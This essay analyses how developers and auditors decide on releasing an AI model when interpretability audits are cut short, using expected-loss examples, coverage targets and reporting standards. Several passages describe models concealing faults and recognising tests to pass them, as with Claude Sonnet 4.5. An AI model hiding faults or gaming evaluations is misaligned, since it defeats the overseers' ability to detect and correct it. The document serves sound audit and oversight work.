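Suppose the search has reached a detection rate of 25%, and more time would raise it to 75%. If the auditor stops now, the developer blocks the model, at a loss of 10. If the auditor continues, there is about a 1% chance of finding a fault, in which case the developer also blocks the model. Otherwise the developer releases it, at an expected loss of 5.1. The overall expected loss from continuing is also about 5.1, which is about 4.9 less than the loss from stopping now. The developer should delay if the loss from the delay itself is smaller than that difference.

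A shorter extension could be worth nothing. If the auditor could only get from 25% to 50%, the developer would block the model whatever the auditor found. An auditor offered two more days should therefore ask whether any result from them would change the decision.

Delay can also be worthwhile after release has become better than blocking. At 75%, continuing to 95% would be worth another 4.0, because the auditor would probably find the fault if there is one. False alarms reduce these values. If the extra work from 25% to 75% also led the auditor to condemn 5% of sound models, it would be worth 4.4 instead of 4.9.

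The developer may have better options than blocking the release. Suppose a restricted release gives up 4 units of benefit and reduces the harm from a fault to 250 units. Suppose also that monitoring a full release gives up 1 unit of benefit and reduces the harm from a fault to 700 units, since it catches some problems in time.

| Option | Before any search (2.0%) | After a clean search at 25% (1.5%) | After a clean search at 75% (0.5%) |
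|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Restrict access | 9.0 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Release with monitoring | 15.0 | 11.6 | 4.6 |
| Release without monitoring | 20.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

With these figures, restriction is the best choice after the weaker search, and blocking is best only if the chance of a fault is above 2.4%. The extra search is now worth 3.2 instead of 4.9, because the developer can fall back on restriction. But the auditor can continue working during the restricted release, which also reduces the loss from delay. These results assume that restriction limits the harm, which it would not do if the fault were a tendency to damage the developer's own systems.

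### When the detection rate is unknown

Auditors rarely know what share of faults their search would find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says a key assumption of model evaluation is that existing techniques can detect misalignment, and describes auditing games as a way to test this.

Suppose the auditor thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. A single decision between blocking and releasing depends only on the average, 50%, at which blocking has a very slightly lower expected loss. Learning the true rate would reduce the expected loss by about 2.4, because about half the time the developer would discover that it could safely release the model and avoid the loss from blocking. Developers can get this information by planting faults in test models before the deadline, and they can use it again for later models audited with the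 same tools.

Two auditors can reach opposite decisions from the same short record. In Anthropic's auditing game, all three teams with full access found the hidden objective. An auditor who began by treating every detection rate as equally likely would now expect a rate of 80%, put the expected loss from release at 4.1, and approve the release. An auditor who used the lower confidence limit of 37% would put the expected loss at 12.7 and block it. Expected loss is calculated from the average detection rate, but after only three cases that average depends heavily on the starting assumption. The auditor should give the developer both figures and say that the decision depends on which one the developer accepts.

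### Faults that make themselves harder to find

A faulty model will pass more tests if it hides its fault. Suppose the 2% chance of a fault is made up of a 1% chance of an ordinary fault and a 1% chance of a concealed one. The search finds 75% of ordinary faults but only 10% of concealed ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 1.2%, and blocking is better. An auditor who applied the 75% rate to both kinds would put the chance at 0.5% and recommend release.

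Nearly four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from concealed faults. Catching every ordinary fault would reduce the expected loss from release only from 11.6 to 9.1, whereas raising the detection rate for concealed faults from 10% to 50% would reduce it to 7.6. So once a search has caught most of the ordinary faults, the auditor should usually spend the remaining time on a method that is harder for a deceptive model to evade.

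A very good test result can be a reason for concern. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Part of the rise could be a side effect of the intervention, as with the similar experiment on Opus 4.7.

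Suppose only 10% of sound models would get a perfect score on a test, because most make a few minor mistakes, while 60% of faulty models would get one by recognising the test. A perfect score would then raise the chance of a fault from 2% to 11%. In the main example, a pass cannot raise the chance of a fault, because every sound model passes.

### Requiring a coverage target

Auditors can respond to these uncertainties by withholding an all-clear until the audit has met a coverage target that they and the developer set in advance. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and proposes that regulators require developers to halt if evaluations show unacceptable danger, or if nobody has adequately justified the assumptions behind the evaluations.

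The best argument for a fixed target is that people judge evidence badly when they want a particular answer. A developer with a launch next week will find reasons why 40% coverage is enough. If it agreed to 80% two months ago, it can't launch at 40% without admitting that it is breaking its own rule. A target also gives the developer a reason to start the audit earlier, since it now faces the consequences if time runs out.

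The main objection is that nobody knows what the coverage target should be. A search with high coverage can still miss many faults. For example, an auditor could label 90% of an SAE's features and miss a fault that the SAE does not represent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar problem in its team's work on SAEs, where researchers reduced reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be for any practical purpose.

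A target for the detection rate would be better, but it has to vary with the stakes and the initial chance of a fault. In the worked example, release becomes the better choice at a detection rate just above 50%. If the loss from a faulty release were 10,000, the rate would have to be about 95%. If the initial chance of a fault were only 0.5%, release would be the better choice even without a search, and a fixed target would hold back the model needlessly.

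### Treating interpretability as one signal among several

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to become reliable enough to depend on alone. Others have been more hopeful about interpretability. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems' inner workings before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Some people, once including Nanda, went further and argued that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect a deceptive AI, since a model can fake its answers more easily than its internal computation.

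Nanda's reasons are that interpretability tools miss things and that researchers misread what they find, usually with no known correct answer to check against. Models also seem to contain many messy, half-learned rules alongside the mechanisms researchers can describe. The hardest task is proving that a model lacks something. An auditor who finds no mechanism for deception can't easily tell whether the search missed one, and it is unclear whether understanding 90% of the model, or even 99.99%, would be enough. Nanda is not very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI systems doing research could find better methods.

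He concludes that auditors should combine imperfect methods. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, he said safety needs "a portfolio of different things" and praised probes as a simple technique that works. By December, his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue that partial understanding can be enough, because the researchers improved the audit without knowing in detail how the model recognised tests.

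The worked example shows why this could succeed. Suppose behavioural tests would find 50% of faults and interpretability 25%. A clean result from either method alone doesn't justify release. But if the two methods miss faults independently, together they miss only 37.5%. The expected loss from release after two clean results is then 7.6, so adding interpretability changes the decision to release, even though it is the weaker method.

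The main difficulty with this position is that it depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If interpretability finds only faults that the behavioural tests would also have found, the expected cost is still 10.1 and the developer should block the release. There is also no natural point at which a portfolio is good enough, so people can excuse a weakness in each method by pointing to the others. Developers can partly answer both objections by testing every method in the portfolio on the same planted faults and counting how many faults they all miss.

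### Allowing alarms but no reassurance

A stricter view is that partial findings can raise concern but should never lower it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) come close to this view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a test can prove a model has a capability, but that failing the test is not strong evidence that the model lacks it. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. With better software around it, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several. They also argue that tests which tempt a model to misbehave can reveal misalignment but "never provide robust evidence of alignment", because a sophisticated model might detect them.

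As a rule about belief, the strict view contradicts Bayes' rule. Before the 25% search in the worked example, the auditor has a 0.5% chance of finding a fault. If finding nothing left the chance of a fault at 2%, the auditor's average belief after the search would be 0.5% × 100% + 99.5% × 2%, or about 2.5%. The auditor would then expect to become more worried just by searching, and should have started at 2.5%. If finding a fault would raise concern, finding nothing has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly. This is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart, who say the evidence is not strong or robust but don't call it worthless. They also limit their conclusions to evaluations based on observed behaviour, so their argument does not directly cover white-box evidence.

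Evaluators do let clean results reassure them. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage rested on four general claims, one of which was that the alignment assessment, which included interpretability work, had found no evidence of a problem. In its March 2026 review summary, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR mainly disagreed about the assessment's sensitivity, because evaluation awareness might have weakened it and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. It therefore gave some weight to both the assessment and the period of public use, while asking how much each would have caught.

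The strict view makes more sense as a rule about incentives. If developers get credit for every clean search, they have a reason to run many weak ones. Ten searches that each find the same easy 5% of faults still find only 5% in total, but a reader who assumes the searches are independent would think they find about 40%. A reasonable compromise is to count a clean search towards an all-clear only if someone has measured its detection rate on comparable faults. Auditors could still find an unmeasured search slightly reassuring, but developers could not present it as evidence of safety.

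### Fixing the rules before the audit starts

Before the audit, the developer and auditor should agree on what findings would lead to each verdict and what will happen to the model if the verdict is inconclusive. The French evaluation institute INESIA, in a paper that UK AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise first determine what is relevant to the decision. In an interpretability audit, this means leaving out any experiment that would lead to the same choice whatever its result.

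The agreement might be as short as this:

- The auditor can raise an alarm at any point, if steering a feature causes a listed problem and steering a control feature does not.
- The auditor gives an all-clear on a listed problem only after finishing the planned search, and only if the same search found at least 75% of comparable planted faults.
- Any other result is inconclusive, and the auditor has to give the reason.
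- If a verdict is inconclusive at the deadline, the developer restricts the model to a small group until the auditor has finished.

The second rule makes the auditor wait because an adaptive search usually can't justify an early pass. The third requires a reason because readers need to know whether more time would help. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, labels an inconclusive result either "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty", and has a separate label for questions that nobody evaluated. Its rules for classifying results are fixed before each run. An auditor of a new model would need at least one more reason, for work that the developer's access terms made impossible.

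The agreement should cover the method of analysis too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares 7,561 defensible ways of analysing the circuits behind one model's behaviour on one task. Two analyses chosen at random led to different claims 73% of the time, far above the 20% limit set beforehand. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and the next, from 28%, was that it came from late layers. An auditor who picks an analysis after seeing the results could therefore support either claim.

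Choosing one analysis in advance prevents this kind of selection, but the choice may still be arbitrary. It would be safer to plan two or three different analyses and report only the claims on which they agree. An auditor with time for only one can limit the verdict to effects confirmed by experiment and leave out the claim about where those effects come from.

Plans also have to allow for surprises. If the auditor notices something strange that is not on the list, they should follow it up and report it as exploratory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for evaluators who revise a test along the way to record each change, the reason for it and how it affected the results. The guidance mainly concerns automated tests of capabilities, but an interpretability auditor can keep the same record.

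### Deciding what to examine first

An auditor who may be interrupted should start where a fault is most likely to be. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features that might be relevant, and the auditor believes there is a 60% chance that a serious fault, if the model has one, involves one of the 50 most suspicious features. If examining the feature involved reveals the fault 90% of the time, checking those 50 gives a detection rate of 54%, just enough to justify release in the worked example. Checking 50 features at random would give a rate of 4.5%.

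However, the 60% figure is only the auditor's judgement, and the ranking could be wrong. The auditor can check the ranking by examining a random sample of the other 950 features. If a sample of 100 contains no harmful features, fewer than about 3% of the 950 are likely to be harmful, apart from any that the examination would miss. This doesn't rule out the possibility that one of them is dangerous. But if the auditor finds a harmful feature in the sample, the ranking has missed something important and the 54% figure is no longer credible.

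An auditor who leaves the random sample until the end may run out of time before starting it. The auditor can avoid this by examining one randomly chosen feature after every four suspicious ones. Whenever the work stops, the auditor will have examined the most suspicious features down to a known point in the list, plus a small random sample of the rest.

### Reporting what the auditor did not do

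Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. It covers six subjects:

- who the auditors were
- what they evaluated
- how they evaluated it
- what access and resources they had, including time
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

Throughout, the auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

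In a study of 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, only 7 reports included any information about the auditors' access, computing power or time, and only 3 about how the auditors were chosen, their contracts or their conflicts of interest. None described what would make the findings obsolete, such as further training of the model. Among 21 laws, standards and company policies, only 2 required or recommended that reports disclose access and resources. These counts measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluations, and newer system cards may disclose more. Still, readers of most of these reports could not have told whether the auditors had run out of time.

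Filling in a card takes time from the audit, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, and this matters most when the deadline is close. The auditor can complete most of the card before the audit starts, because the team, scope, access and payment are already settled. The rest should come from a log the auditor keeps while working. One of the ten experts the researchers interviewed said that time and other resources are hard to measure when an evaluation gets chaotic, so an auditor who waits until the last evening will probably have to guess these figures.

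The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a shorter minimum that includes limitations, unknowns and potential conflicts of interest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives some of this information before summarizing its findings on AI agents at four companies. It states the dates of the assessment, February 16 to March 16, and whether the companies had removed any information important to the conclusions.

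For an interrupted audit, the most useful addition would be a list of the unfinished planned work, noting which verdict each item could have changed.

### Who sets the deadline and who gains from it

The developer usually sets the deadline, and the experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* described a conflict between audit schedules and commercial pressure to release quickly. If the developer can release a model whenever the auditor hasn't objected by the deadline, it benefits when the auditor runs out of time, so it has little reason to provide access early or answer the auditor's questions promptly.

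The worked example shows how large this effect can be. After the 25% search, the expected loss is 15.1 from release and 10 from blocking. But suppose the developer bears only 300 of the 1,000 units of harm from a faulty release, and users and the public bear the rest. The developer's expected loss from release is then 4.5, so it will prefer to release a model it ought to hold back, even if it reads the evidence correctly.

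Anthropic's recent commitments show how much a developer can decide for itself. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned to use interpretability, among other methods, to audit any significantly more capable model before public release. For new internal deployments, a company officer could allow temporary use before the audit was complete, and usually would. Anthropic was only moderately confident about the interpretability work, which was "at risk of taking longer than initial release dates", and set no minimum for how much of it had to be complete.

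In October, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence, but that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. The company wrote the goal, judged its own progress and decided when to drop it. It also published all of this, so readers could learn more than they could from a developer with no public goals.

Outside reviewers can limit this freedom by saying publicly when they are not convinced. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. An evaluator can therefore refuse to endorse a conclusion without finding the models dangerous. The review came three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so it could not affect the original release decision.

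Reviewers who depend on a developer for access or income may find it harder to refuse. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor, as well as some alternatives. Anthropic promises in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators embedded in AI companies, including who would fund them and how to protect their independence.

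If the default for an unfinished audit were a restricted release, the developer would have a reason to start early and give the auditor what they need. The auditor might then work too slowly, since people are more likely to blame them for a missed fault than for a month's delay. The agreement can address this by setting a deadline for the listed work and extending it only for a named experiment that could still change the decision.
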